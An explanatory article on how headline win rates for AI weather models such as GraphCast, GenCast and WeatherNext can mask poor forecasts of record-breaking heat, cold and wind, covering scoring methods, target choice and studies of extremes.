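# How win-rate claims for AI science models can hide failures on rare extremes

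## What win-rate claims say and what they are about

AI models now forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and identify promising materials, and their developers tend to sum up a model's quality in one figure. In weather forecasting that figure is usually a win rate, which is the share of tested quantities on which one model has a lower average error than another. A win rate is easy to quote and is often a sound way to compare average errors. But a model can have a lower average error on almost every quantity and still do worse in the rare cases where errors do the most harm, such as a record heatwave or a molecule unlike any in its training data.

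### One claim, read closely

The best-known win rate dates from November 2023, when Google DeepMind presented its AI weather model GraphCast. In *GraphCast*, Lam (2023) reported that the model's predictions were more accurate than those of HRES, the leading conventional forecast, on more than 90% of 1,380 "test variables and forecast lead times". GraphCast has since had three successors, but win-rate claims still take the same form.

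HRES is a physics-based model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs on a supercomputer. It starts from an estimate of the current weather and solves the equations of the atmosphere forward in time. GraphCast is a neural network that contains none of these equations. It learned from about four decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Each prediction becomes input for the next step, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on a single specialised chip.

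Each of the 1,380 targets is one variable at one height and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). For example, temperature about a kilometre and a half up counts as one target at three days ahead and another at three and a half. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper behind the announcement, scored five variables at 13 heights and four more at the surface. That makes 69 combinations, each scored at 20 lead times from 12 hours to ten days, for a total of 1,380. The GraphCast model predicts 227 quantities in all, so the count leaves out more than two thirds of them. Rain is among those left out, because the rainfall data available for scoring had known biases.

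A model beats HRES on a target if it has a lower root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and actual values. If a forecast misses the temperature at four places by 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees, the squares are 1, 1, 1 and 25, their mean is 7, and the RMSE is about 2.6 degrees. This is higher than the average miss of 2 degrees because squaring gives the large miss more weight. Lam and colleagues computed an area-weighted RMSE for each forecast over a global grid of more than a million points, then averaged the results over about 730 forecasts from 2018. Each model's score on a target therefore summarizes a full year of weather over the whole planet in one number. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9%.

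The "actual values" are themselves estimates, because nobody measures the atmosphere at a million evenly spaced points. Stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, which a reanalysis fills by running a physics-based model over past dates and correcting it with observations. The result is a complete reconstruction of past weather on a grid. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, supplied both GraphCast's training data and the values against which Lam and colleagues scored it. They scored HRES against the starting states of later HRES forecasts, because HRES would have shown an error against ERA5 even at the start of its forecast. They also started GraphCast only from the two times of day at which ERA5 uses no more future observations than HRES does. These choices are careful and don't obviously favour either side, but they mean that each model was scored against a different estimate of the weather.

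Most of the targets that HRES won lie in the stratosphere, the layer above the one where weather happens, which the GraphCast team had given very little weight in training. Excluding the highest level, GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9% of the remaining 1,280 targets; excluding the two highest, it was significantly better on 99.7% of 1,180. Lam quoted the 99.7% in the public announcement as the result for the troposphere, the layer nearest the ground, where forecasts matter most to people. It was reasonable to report that figure, but the win rate for the same forecasts is 90% or nearly 100% depending on which levels are counted.

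### The same form of claim, with new opponents

GraphCast produces one forecast at a time, and a single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is. Weather services therefore rely on ensembles. Forecasters run many simulations, each from a slightly different estimate of the current weather (Kitsios, 2024, *AI weather models beat traditional forecasts*). If 10 of 50 simulations put tomorrow's temperature above 35 degrees, the forecast probability of such a day is 20%. ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, has 50 of these simulations in addition to its main run.

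Google DeepMind's next model, GenCast, also produces ensembles. It starts each member from different random noise and refines the noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, December 2024) reported that GenCast had greater skill than ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets in the 2019 test year. An earlier version of the work, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), put the figure at 97.4%.

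Skill here means a lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a whole forecast distribution lies from the outcome. For an ensemble, it is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the members themselves. Suppose two members forecast 28 and 32 degrees and the temperature reaches 33. They miss by 5 and 1, or 3 on average. The average distance between members, counting each one's zero distance from itself, is 2, and half of that is 1, so the CRPS is 2 degrees. If both members had forecast 30, the average miss would still have been 3, but with no spread to subtract, the CRPS would have been 3 degrees. Spread lowers the CRPS when the outcome is far from the centre of the forecast and raises it when the outcome is at the centre. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the size of the miss.

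GraphCast's 90% and GenCast's 97.2% are not directly comparable, because the opponent, score, test year and table of targets all differ. GenCast's table covers only eight heights, all in the troposphere, because the public archive of ENS forecasts holds the full set of ensemble members only at those heights. It therefore leaves out the stratosphere, where GraphCast lost on most of its targets. Price and colleagues also caution that the 1,320 targets are not independent tasks, because weather variables depend on one another. For example, a model that predicts a day's pressure well will usually predict that day's wind well too.

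The baseline changed again with WeatherNext 2. Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025), published on 17 November 2025, reports that the new model surpasses "our previous state-of-the-art WeatherNext model" on 99.9% of variables and lead times. That previous model is GenCast under its product name. The 99.9% therefore compares two generations of one company's models, but a reader who remembers the older claims could easily think it means that WeatherNext 2 beats physics-based forecasting on nearly every measure.

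The technical paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), reports an average improvement in CRPS of 6.5% over GenCast, and a maximum of 18%. Google's developer guide describes the gain as "around 10-20%", which is hard to reconcile with that average. The test was cleaner than earlier ones in one respect, because Alet and colleagues started both models from the same operational data and scored them against the same data, for 2023.

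With WeatherNext 3, the current model, Google no longer headlines a win rate. Its announcement of 3 September 2026, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, bases the claim in its title on live evaluations by Brightband, an outside organisation that tracks forecasting systems under operational conditions. For rain at short lead times, the announcement reports best-case ("up to") improvements in CRPS of 60% when measured against a NASA satellite product, 30% against American ground radar and 10% against rain gauges. The satellite product was also among the model's training targets, so Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, do not count it as an independent check, whereas the rain gauges, which show the smallest gain, are independent.

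The technical paper still centres on scorecards, the coloured tables from which win rates come. Rasp and colleagues report that WeatherNext 3 outperforms WeatherNext 2 on all surface variables and on "a majority" of targets above the surface, where the margin is roughly 5%. The exceptions are mostly six-hour forecasts, which they consider unimportant because a global forecast takes about seven hours to reach anyone. They also compared the model with its main outside rival, ECMWF's AI ensemble, over six weeks of summer 2026. WeatherNext 3 was better on every variable above the surface, by about 10% on average in the first week of the forecast.

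| Model and date of claim | Opponent | Score and test year | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, November 2023 | HRES, a physics-based model | RMSE, 2018 | More than 90% of 1,380 targets |
| GenCast, December 2024 | ENS, a physics-based ensemble | CRPS, 2019 | 97.2% of 1,320 targets |
| WeatherNext 2, November 2025 | GenCast, its own predecessor | CRPS, 2023 | 99.9% of variables and lead times |
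| WeatherNext 3, September 2026 | Mainly WeatherNext 2 and ENS | Mainly CRPS, 2024 | "Most advanced and accurate"; CRPS for rain up to 60% better |

Summaries of these claims often drop the word "target". Scimex's *Climate*, a press summary of the GenCast paper, reports that the model outperformed ENS in "97.2% of cases". Google now describes GraphCast's result as a win on over 90% of "tested cases and variables". Most readers will take a case to be an occasion, such as a day, a storm or a forecast for their town. They would then conclude that GenCast gives the better forecast on 97 days out of 100, which nobody has claimed. A model can win on a target while losing on a large minority of days, and the worst storm of the year may fall on one of those days.

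Other sciences have similar headline figures. For models that predict how a small molecule sits in a protein, the usual figure is the share of structures in which the predicted position is within a set distance, often two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre), of the position found by experiment. For models that predict the effects of mutations, it is the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements, averaged over many experiments (assays).

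In materials science, developers cite a model's rank on a public leaderboard, which may order models by how well they tell stable crystals from unstable ones. They also report a mean error, typically in the predicted energy per atom.

### Extreme outcomes and unfamiliar inputs

"Rare" can describe an unusual result or an unusual starting point, and a model may handle one and fail on the other.

An extreme outcome is an observed value far in the tail of its distribution. Price and colleagues give the example of a possible heatwave with a temperature seen about once in seven years, above the 99.99th percentile for the place. The preceding days may be ordinary, the high pressure may be of a sort that recurs most summers, and the training data may well contain hotter days. Such a heatwave is hard to forecast because there are few similar cases to learn from, and forecasting it matters because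 an unprepared population would suffer harm. If putting relief supplies in place costs a twentieth of that harm, it is worth acting as soon as the probability of the heatwave passes 5%.

A win rate gives no separate information about days with extreme weather, so developers test extremes on their own. The results are often good. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast was better than HRES at identifying the hottest 2% of conditions for each place and season five and ten days ahead, but worse at 12 hours. Price and colleagues found GenCast more useful than ENS for decisions about temperatures and winds beyond the 99.99th percentile. Alet and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 matched GenCast on such temperatures and beat it on such winds. There is less evidence for heavy rain. Rasp and colleagues stopped their threshold tests of WeatherNext 3 at 4 millimetres in six hours, a moderate amount,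 and left extreme rain to future work because heavier events become too sparse to score reliably.

An unfamiliar input is a case unlike the training data, whether or not the outcome is extreme. WeatherNext 3 can predict temperature anywhere on Earth, but it learned to do so from weather stations, which are plentiful in Europe and North America and scarce in high mountains. During development, Rasp and colleagues noticed strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. These biases could appear even in ordinary weather, because the model had hardly any examples from those places. The team added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values from reanalysis and HRES data, and the biases shrank greatly.

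The episode affects how to read Google DeepMind's promise, on its current product page *WeatherNext 3*, of more accurate forecasts "even in locations the model hasn't encountered in training". Rasp and colleagues found evidence for this. They kept a random 5% of land stations out of training, and the model's errors there were only a few per cent larger than at the stations it had trained on. But a random sample of stations has roughly the same geographic distribution as the whole network, so good results on it are strong evidence about a new site in Ohio and much weaker evidence about one in the Andes.

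An AI model's inputs can differ from its training data even when the weather hasn't changed. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF switched to a new version of its physics-based model, which supplies the starting states for WeatherNext 3 and competing models. From that day, every AI model that relies on those states received slightly different data, in calm weather as much as in storms. Rasp and colleagues trained the operational WeatherNext 3 on data up to the end of June, including test output from the new version, to give it as many examples of that version as possible, whereas the training data for the operational WeatherNext 2 included none.

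Some cases are both extreme and unfamiliar. On 29 June 2021 the village of Lytton in western Canada reached 49.6 degrees Celsius, more than four degrees above any temperature the country had recorded before that week. The high pressure over the region was also stronger than any in the preceding decades of data. Such cases are especially hard for a model that uses its own output as its next input. To forecast the build-up correctly, it has to work from atmospheric states that are further from its training data at each step, and it misses the record if the forecast drifts back towards familiar states.

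## How counting wins and averaging errors shrink rare events

To calculate a win rate, evaluators average each model's errors within a target, then count the targets each model wins. Averaging gives rare events almost no weight, and counting discards the size of each win or loss.

### Averaging over places and times

Suppose that a target's cases, each of them one place at one time, fall into a common group and a rare group, and that the rare cases make up a share p of the total. The target's mean squared error (MSE) is then:

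MSE = (1 − p) × MSE in common cases + p × MSE in rare cases

This holds exactly, wherever one draws the line between the groups. The final score multiplies the error on rare cases by p, their share of all cases, and for record-breaking weather p is tiny. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counted the heat records of 2020, meaning temperatures above anything in the 1979–2017 data for the same place and calendar month. The count included 244,450 grid cells, which cover the world's land outside the Antarctic region, twice a day for 366 days, or about 179 million cases. Of these, 162,751 were heat records, which is 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

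Suppose an AI model has an MSE of 3.6 K² in common cases and a physics-based model has 4.0 K² (a kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius). On heat records, the AI model's MSE is 25 K² and the physics-based model's is 9 K², so the AI model typically misses a record by 5 degrees and the physics-based model by 3.

| Invented example, MSE in K² | Common cases (99.91%) | Heat records (0.09%) | All cases |
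|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 3.6 | 25 | 3.62 |
| Physics-based model | 4.0 | 9 | 4.00 |

The AI model wins the target easily. Its poor forecasts of records raise its overall MSE from 3.60 to 3.62, while its small advantage everywhere else lowers its MSE by 0.4 relative to its rival's. It would lose only if its MSE on records were about 440 K² higher than its rival's, because 0.4 divided by p is roughly 440. That is a typical miss of 21 degrees, such as a forecast of 14 degrees for a day that reaches 35. Cold records were about five times rarer than heat records in 2020, so the gap for them would have to be about five times as large.

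Squaring the errors gives heat records a little more weight. They are 0.09% of the cases in this example but contribute 0.6% of the AI model's MSE. GenCast's win rate is based on the CRPS, which is also a plain average over places and times but doesn't square the errors, so a large error counts for less than it would in an MSE.

The real forecasts for 2020 showed the same pattern as the invented ones. GraphCast and another AI model, Fuxi, beat HRES on temperature at most lead times across all cases, but Zhang and colleagues found that both lost to HRES on temperature records at almost all lead times.

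GraphCast's published RMSE scores also use an unusual order of operations. The usual RMSE averages the squared errors over all forecasts and then takes the square root. Lam and colleagues took the root for each forecast first and then averaged the roots, following the convention of WeatherBench, a public benchmark for AI weather models. For ten forecasts, nine with an MSE of 4 and one with an MSE of 100, the usual method gives an RMSE of 3.7, while averaging the roots gives 2.8. Both models are scored the same way, so the convention doesn't obviously favour either, but it reduces the effect of a very bad forecast on the score.

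Averaging over the globe also shrinks events that cover a small area. The grid has 1,440 cells around every circle of latitude, but the circle at 60 degrees north is half as long as the equator, so a simple average over cells would count each square kilometre there twice as heavily as one at the equator. Lam and colleagues therefore weighted each cell by its area, which is standard practice and clearly right for a global average. But this weighting counts every square kilometre equally, and about 70% of them are sea. A week-long heatwave over a million square kilometres, roughly twice the size of France, covers 0.2% of the Earth's surface for 2% of the year. That is only 0.004% of a global target, so the AI model in the example could miss the whole event by 100 degrees and still win.

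### Counting across targets

A scorecard shows the margin of each win, usually as a shade of blue or red. A win rate ignores the margin, so a lead of 0.1% counts as much as one of 20%. If a model's error is 1% lower than its rival's on nine targets and 30% higher on the tenth, its win rate is 90%, even though its error is 2.1% higher on average.

GraphCast's own results show a milder version of this. In the first version of their paper, Lam and colleagues reported average margins over HRES as well as a win rate. The median margin was 15% one day ahead and 17% five days ahead, but the mean was only 9.2% and 12%. The mean was lower because the losses, though few, were large. A model's error can be at most 100% lower than its rival's, but it can be higher by any amount. The team capped the scorecard's colour scale at twice the error of HRES and printed a number on any cell beyond it.

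A count can also make a near-tie look like a clear loss. GraphCast lost to Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, on two of 252 targets, and its error on those two was 1.7% higher.

The number of targets overstates how many separate tests a model has passed. The clearest case is wind, which forecasters split into an eastward and a northward component. The GraphCast scorecard counts each component as a target at every height and lead time. Lam and colleagues found that the errors in the two components correlate at 0.9998 on average across heights, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For that reason, they left one component out of their main charts at most heights, but they kept both in the total. With 13 heights plus the surface and 20 lead times, 280 of the 1,380 targets, about a fifth, are near-duplicates.

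Targets at nearby heights and lead times also overlap. A zone of high pressure extends through several kilometres of air, and a model that places it correctly for Thursday morning has usually placed it well for Thursday evening. The first version of the GraphCast paper used a lead time every six hours, and GraphCast won 90.0% of 2,760 targets. The final version used one every twelve hours, which halved the number of targets to 1,380, and GraphCast won 90.3% of them. The win rate hardly changed, as one would expect if the dropped targets added little information of their own.

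The team also changed the forecast start times between the two versions, so they are not a controlled comparison. The first version started forecasts at midnight and noon, Greenwich time, when ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours later and HRES from up to three. GraphCast does visibly better from those start times. The final version removed that advantage and the win rate held, which counts in the model's favour.

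In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) measured this sort of redundancy in 112 datasets for testing how well models classify time series, such as sensor readings. Five well-chosen datasets were enough to rank the models almost as the full collection did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. How far a collection can shrink depends on the field, though. For recommender systems, with 30 datasets, careful selection was hardly better than picking at random. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for a weather scorecard.

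### Where the losses are

A model tends to win or lose correlated targets together, so its losses on a scorecard cluster. Comparing GraphCast's win rates with and without the top two levels shows where its losses fall. At the highest level scored, about 20 kilometres up, GraphCast had a statistically significant win on at most one of 100 targets. At the next level, about 16 kilometres up, it had around 64 such wins out of 100. On the remaining 1,180 targets, it missed a significant win only three or four times.

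These levels had little weight in training because Lam and colleagues weighted errors by air pressure, as a stand-in for air density. Everything from the highest scored level upwards received 0.66% of the total weight, although that level alone supplies 7% of the targets. Counting all heights equally thus penalises GraphCast for poor results in thin air that few people care about, but leaving those heights out hides the weakness.

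The first version of the paper also gives win rates without the top levels, 96.6% and then 99.2%, but its totals contain an error. Leaving out one level removes five variables at 40 lead times, or 200 targets, but the paper subtracts 520.

GenCast fell short against ENS, the physics-based ensemble, mostly in the first 36 hours of the forecast. Its scorecard has 1,320 targets, covering 44 combinations of variable and height at 30 lead times from 12 hours to 15 days. In the first version of their paper, Price and colleagues reported significant wins over ENS on 97.4% of all targets and on 99.8% of those more than 36 hours ahead, so GenCast won about 100 of the 132 targets in the first day and a half, or 76%. That is still a clear majority, but weather services issue their last warnings in these hours. Some of the difference may come from the test itself, since ENS started with up to two hours'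 more observations, which should help most early in a forecast.

### What "significant" covers

Both teams checked whether each win could be due to luck. But forecasts made twelve hours apart cover much the same weather, so a year's 730 forecasts are not 730 independent trials. *Long-Range Distillation*, a December 2025 paper on AI models with long time steps, corrects for this by multiplying the number of forecasts by (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between one difference in scores and the next. With 730 forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample is 81.

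Lam and colleagues used a more elaborate correction from ECMWF, where Geer had studied the problem in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (2015). They found that a year of forecasts was equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the target. The lowest numbers were mostly at short lead times and high altitudes. Price and colleagues instead randomly resampled the year 10,000 times for each target, using blocks of consecutive forecasts to keep spells of similar weather together. They called a win significant if the range of plausible differences excluded zero.

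With so many tests, some wins will look significant by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, two equally good models would produce about 69 significant differences in 1,380 tests, roughly half favoring each model. GraphCast had about 1,240 significant wins, so chance can't explain its overall lead, though it could explain an isolated significant result on the scorecard.

A statistically significant win is therefore good evidence that one model has the lower average error. It isn't evidence that the model predicts heat records better, because the test uses the same averages, in which records have very little weight. A longer test period makes the averages more certain but doesn't give records more weight.

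### The choice of targets

The GraphCast team took the heights in its list of targets from WeatherBench and the variables from the scorecard that ECMWF uses to compare each new version of HRES with the previous one. Borrowing them was sensible because it left less room to choose flattering targets. But ECMWF designed its scorecard to compare two versions of the same physics-based model, which are unlikely to differ in the ways that an AI model and a physics-based one do. Lam and colleagues recognised this in the first version of their paper and invited meteorologists to help define broader measures, for instance of storm tracking and preparation for extreme weather.

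Only four of the 69 combinations of variable and height are at the surface: temperature, the two components of wind, and pressure adjusted to sea level. They supply 80 of the 1,380 targets, or 6%. The other targets, all for the air above, are useful because tomorrow's surface weather depends on today's winds aloft. But a model could lose on every surface target and still have a win rate of 94%. Besides rain, the list leaves out gusts, flooding and fire danger.

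A target that seems to cover a hazard may measure a different quantity. Wind damage depends on wind speed, but the scorecard has separate targets for the eastward and northward components. Suppose a 10-metre-per-second wind is equally likely to blow from the east or from the west. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error for the eastward component is the average of the two, which is no wind at all, even though the speed will be 10 metres per second either way. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast strongly underestimates wind speed when it is calculated from the model's components, while GenCast, whose ensemble members are separate scenarios, barely does.

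They also scored forecasts of the highest value within circular regions of 120 to 3,828 kilometres, rather than the value in each grid cell. This is closer to forecasting the highest temperature anywhere in a district. GenCast beat ENS on 97.6% of these targets and on 98.1% of the related regional averages, which were counted separately, so its result barely depended on the choice of target. The team also built an ensemble from GraphCast by starting it from slightly different states of the atmosphere. Its result was much more sensitive to the choice, as it beat ENS on 27% of the standard targets but only 7% of the regional maxima.

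### The choice of opponent

That 27% and GraphCast's 90% against HRES both come from comparing essentially the same neural network with a physics-based ECMWF system. The 90% is for single forecasts, which GraphCast was built to make. The 27% is for ensembles, and the ensemble made from GraphCast was consistently overconfident, with members too close together. Anyone who took the 90% to mean that GraphCast had overtaken physics-based forecasting in general would have been wrong about ensemble forecasts, which are a large part of a weather service's work.

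A win rate depends on the score used as well as the baseline. Price and colleagues found GenCast significantly better than ENS on 97.4% of targets by CRPS, but on 82% by the RMSE of the average of each ensemble's members.

HRES may be an unfairly easy baseline in another respect. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to smooth its forecast where the outcome is uncertain, which lowers its RMSE. HRES always produces a detailed forecast, and each misplaced detail raises its RMSE. Lam and colleagues tested how much this mattered by smoothing each model's forecasts with the filter that lowered their RMSE the most. GraphCast still won 88.0% of the targets. Smoothing therefore accounts for few of its wins, although a win rate doesn't measure how much the margins narrowed.

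### The choice of truth

Developers also choose what data to score forecasts against, and a model usually looks best against data from its own system. Lam and colleagues scored HRES against both ERA5 and the starting states of its own later forecasts, and its errors at short lead times were clearly larger against ERA5. Pangu-Weather's developers had compared it with HRES using ERA5. When Lam and colleagues used the starting states instead, HRES did better than Pangu-Weather on some targets, especially for temperature, although neither model's forecasts had changed.

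The choice of dataset also affects how many rare events are counted. Zhang and colleagues counted the records of 2020 in both ERA5 and the starting states of HRES, using the same 1979–2017 thresholds. The number of heat records was similar, with 162,751 in ERA5 and 170,136 in HRES, but cold records rose from 32,991 to 109,155 and wind records from 53,345 to 338,235. This may be because HRES has a finer grid, which can represent sharper peaks. In the formula above, p for wind records would rise from 0.03% to 0.19%, which is still far too small to affect which model wins.

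Forecasts can be checked against weather station readings, which come from neither model. *ECMWF ACC definition*, a guide to forecast statistics, cautions that forecasts can score differently against observations than against a gridded analysis, an estimate of the weather at a given moment. ECMWF has since made more use of stations. In *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores*, Haiden, Richardson and colleagues describe two measures for users of its ensemble forecasts, both of which compare forecast temperatures near the ground with station readings.

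But stations have a problem too, because a thermometer measures one point and a forecast gives the average for a grid cell. A station on a hill will usually be colder than the average for its cell, so even a perfect forecast of that average will seem wrong. *How Metrics Are Computed*, the documentation of a forecast-scoring service, describes one remedy, subtracting each model's mean error at each station over a 180-day window. This removes the effect of the hill, but it would also remove any constant error that came from the model itself.

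### The case for aggregate scores

Aggregate scores still have value, because looking only at the cases one cares about can leave too few forecasts to compare models reliably. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) reports results by region and by month, which is far more useful to a Brazilian forecaster than a global average. In the south of the country in July, GraphCast had a higher average error than HRES for the pressure pattern about five and a half kilometres up. But the July sample contained only 61 forecasts, and if the two models were equally good, a difference that large would still turn up about one time in six. The result is therefore weak evidence that HRES was better there. A global score over a full year can detect much smaller differences. Lam and colleagues also examined broad regions separately and found that GraphCast's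 advantage generally held across the globe.

Aggregates also make it harder to cherry-pick. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, as Zhang and colleagues note, while AI models have tended to underestimate the intensity of the strongest tropical cyclones. Someone could pick Dubai to promote the models or a cyclone to discredit them, but neither example would be much help in judging how they would predict the next event. A long list of targets fixed in advance leaves less room for such selection. The GraphCast team also didn't look at its test years until it had finished developing the model, so it couldn't adjust the model to improve the result.

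Aggregate scores do track progress. ECMWF measures its performance with headline scores agreed with its member states. Its 2025 evaluation reports clear improvements after a model upgrade in November 2024, including fewer large errors in the ensemble's forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground. Better averages and fewer large errors will often come together, since a better description of the atmosphere should help with both. But one total isn't enough, because performance can differ between variables. In the same evaluation, ECMWF kept its overall lead over other centres for the upper air, but some of them had partly moved ahead for surface variables, especially at short range.

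Hoffman, Boukabara and colleagues, in *An Empirical cumulative density function approach*, use a better summary of many scores than a count of wins. They convert each score to its position within a reference set of scores and then average the positions. The result is easy to read and suitable for significance tests, and a narrow win need not count as much as a wide one. But it is still an average, and if the original scores give a heatwave a weight of 0.004%, no later step can restore the heatwave's influence.

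Researchers have studied how much rankings on other AI benchmarks depend on the mix of tasks, and their results differ. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) ranks nine collections of training text by how well language models trained on them do in eleven tests. Leaving out any one test barely changed the order. The rank correlation with the ranking from all eleven tests never fell below 0.900, and in most cases the order stayed the same.

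Other rankings depend more on the choice of test data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, found that Mistral Small 3.1 came first on some summarisation datasets and 27th on others. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment that built 1,000-question tests with four different mixes of subjects and repeated the process 100 times. The mix changed the ranks of individual models and sometimes reversed the order of two models, even when the overall ranking stayed broadly the same. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares image models by averaging their ranks instead of their scores, so that no single dataset or measure dominates, but it concedes that such a ranking loses nuance.

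These findings are compatible. A ranking is stable when its tests measure similar things, and it shifts when the tests differ or their proportions change. Leaving out one test at a time shows whether the ranking depends on any single test in the set, but not how it would change if a new test were added. GraphCast's scorecard has hundreds of overlapping targets, so it might pass this check easily even though it doesn't include rain.

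Weather services have a stricter rule for deciding whether to change their own models. Benjamin (2015), in a set of principles for checking forecasts, asks that a change help in at least some conditions and "do no harm" in the others, across regions, seasons, times of day and observing systems. Under this rule, many small wins don't offset one serious loss, so GraphCast's results in the stratosphere would need an explanation whatever its win rate. But the rule only works if someone checks for harm, which for record heat means scoring the records separately from the other 99.91% of cases.

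## Why AI weather models underpredict records

When researchers score records separately, they find that many AI weather models tend to forecast record heat as too cool, record cold as too mild and record wind as too weak. This is partly because training rewards the models for predicting an average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. Neural networks may also be unable to extrapolate, meaning that their predictions become unreliable beyond the range of their training data. Either problem would make forecasts too mild, but the remedies differ. Averaging comes from the training goal, which developers can change, while a failure to extrapolate comes from gaps in the data and could persist under a new goal.

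### How training turns an uncertain storm into a weak one

Suppose that in five days there is a 20% chance of a storm with winds of 40 metres per second, and that the wind will otherwise be 15 metres per second. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 15 = 20 metres per second

A forecast of 20 has an expected squared error of 100. A forecast of 15 would score 125 and a forecast of 40 would score 500, so a model that minimises squared error learns to forecast 20. This is the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes given what is known when the forecast starts. But the wind won't be 20 whether or not the storm arrives, and a forecast of 20 is too low to prompt an evacuation.

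Suppose there is a 20% chance of a storm with winds of 40 metres per second, and winds will otherwise reach 15. A model that averages these outcomes will forecast 20, even if it represents storms perfectly well. If the chance of the storm rises to 90% the day before, the average rises to 37.5, so averaging should distort the forecast most when the outcome is still very uncertain. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) explains that HRES instead simulates one physically possible course of the weather. In this example, it would forecast 40 or 15, but never 20.

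Averaging also makes forecasts look worse as the chosen events become more extreme. Suppose that temperatures of 32, 34, 36, 38 and 40 degrees are equally likely, so a forecast of the conditional mean is 36. If the old record is 37, the outcomes that break it average 39, and the forecast is on average 3 degrees too low for them. If only outcomes above 39 count, it is 4 degrees too low. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any ideal forecast of the mean, raising the threshold never reduces the average underprediction as long as the forecast information stays the same.

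### Records scored on their own

The largest test of these models on records is the April 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They compared each value only with ERA5 data for the same place and calendar month, so a mild December day could set a heat record for December. They kept the 1979–2017 records as the thresholds for both test years, 2018 and 2020, because a model doesn't learn from new records after its training ends.

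The study compared HRES with three AI models that produce single forecasts: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The reversal described for temperature also appeared for wind. All three AI models beat HRES on wind across all weather in 2020 but lost to it on records, at almost every lead time. Pangu-Weather also lost on temperature records, but it hadn't led on temperature across all weather. HRES's advantage on records was largest in the first few days and shrank beyond day five.

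The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, and most of the error was bias toward less extreme values. Zhang and colleagues say the forecasts behave as if each place had a soft cap on how extreme its weather could be. HRES also underpredicted heat and wind records broken by a wide margin, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

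The AI models also forecast too few records, so they missed many. HRES forecast about as many as its own starting states contained, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. The team then tested a simple correction, raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts in proportion to how much they usually varied at that place and month. Raising them catches more records but causes more false alarms. At any share of records caught, HRES still had fewer false alarms than GraphCast. By contrast, GraphCast did well on more moderate extremes, such as the hottest 2% of conditions.

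Zhang and colleagues checked these results in several ways:

- They repeated the test for 2018, when the tropical Pacific was moving from its cool phase, La Niña, to its warm phase, El Niño. In 2020 it moved the other way. HRES led in both years.
- They kept only the largest record per month in each grid cell, so that a long heatwave couldn't count many times over at the same place.
- They defined records within a moving 31-day window instead of a calendar month. This cut the number of heat records in 2020 by 44%, and HRES still led.
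- They added forecasts for two other times of day, which brought in more records from South America, Southeast Asia and Australia.
- They scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the starting states of HRES, so that all the models faced the same reference.
- They chose cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast forecast a record, whatever happened next. This answers part of the objection that scoring only observed records favours HRES, though it leaves far fewer cases.

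These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from one unusual year or one definition of a record. But the study covers models from 2023 and, like the GraphCast scorecard, leaves out rain. It doesn't compare forecasts with weather station measurements, and one heatwave can still count many times across neighbouring cells. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because they learn from the same historical data, but didn't test any.

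### Separating the causes

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. The growing bias is weak evidence for this, since an ideal forecast of the mean would show it too. The number of records each model forecasts is better evidence about averaging. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with records defined from 1979–2019, and ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records. GraphCast forecast 3,888 heat records two days ahead, whether or not they matched those in ERA5, but only 1,966 ten days ahead. Fuxi's count fell from 4,616 to 1,158, and its count of wind records fell from 1,096 to 38. The heat record count for HRES, which doesn't average, fell only from 5,489 to 4,874. These declines are what one would expect if averaging flattens forecasts as uncertainty grows, although Pangu-Weather's counts changed much less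 than those of the other two AI models.

But averaging can't explain everything. If a physics-based model makes one realistic run from the same information in the example of the storm with a 20% chance, that run will have forecast the storm only a fifth of the time when it arrives. Its RMSE on those occasions is 22.4 metres per second, slightly worse than the averaged forecast's 20. Single realistic runs therefore produce the right number of storms over many forecasts, but they don't have smaller errors on the storms that occur. If HRES does have smaller errors on those storms, it must have better information about them, produce stronger extremes in general, or benefit from how the errors are measured.

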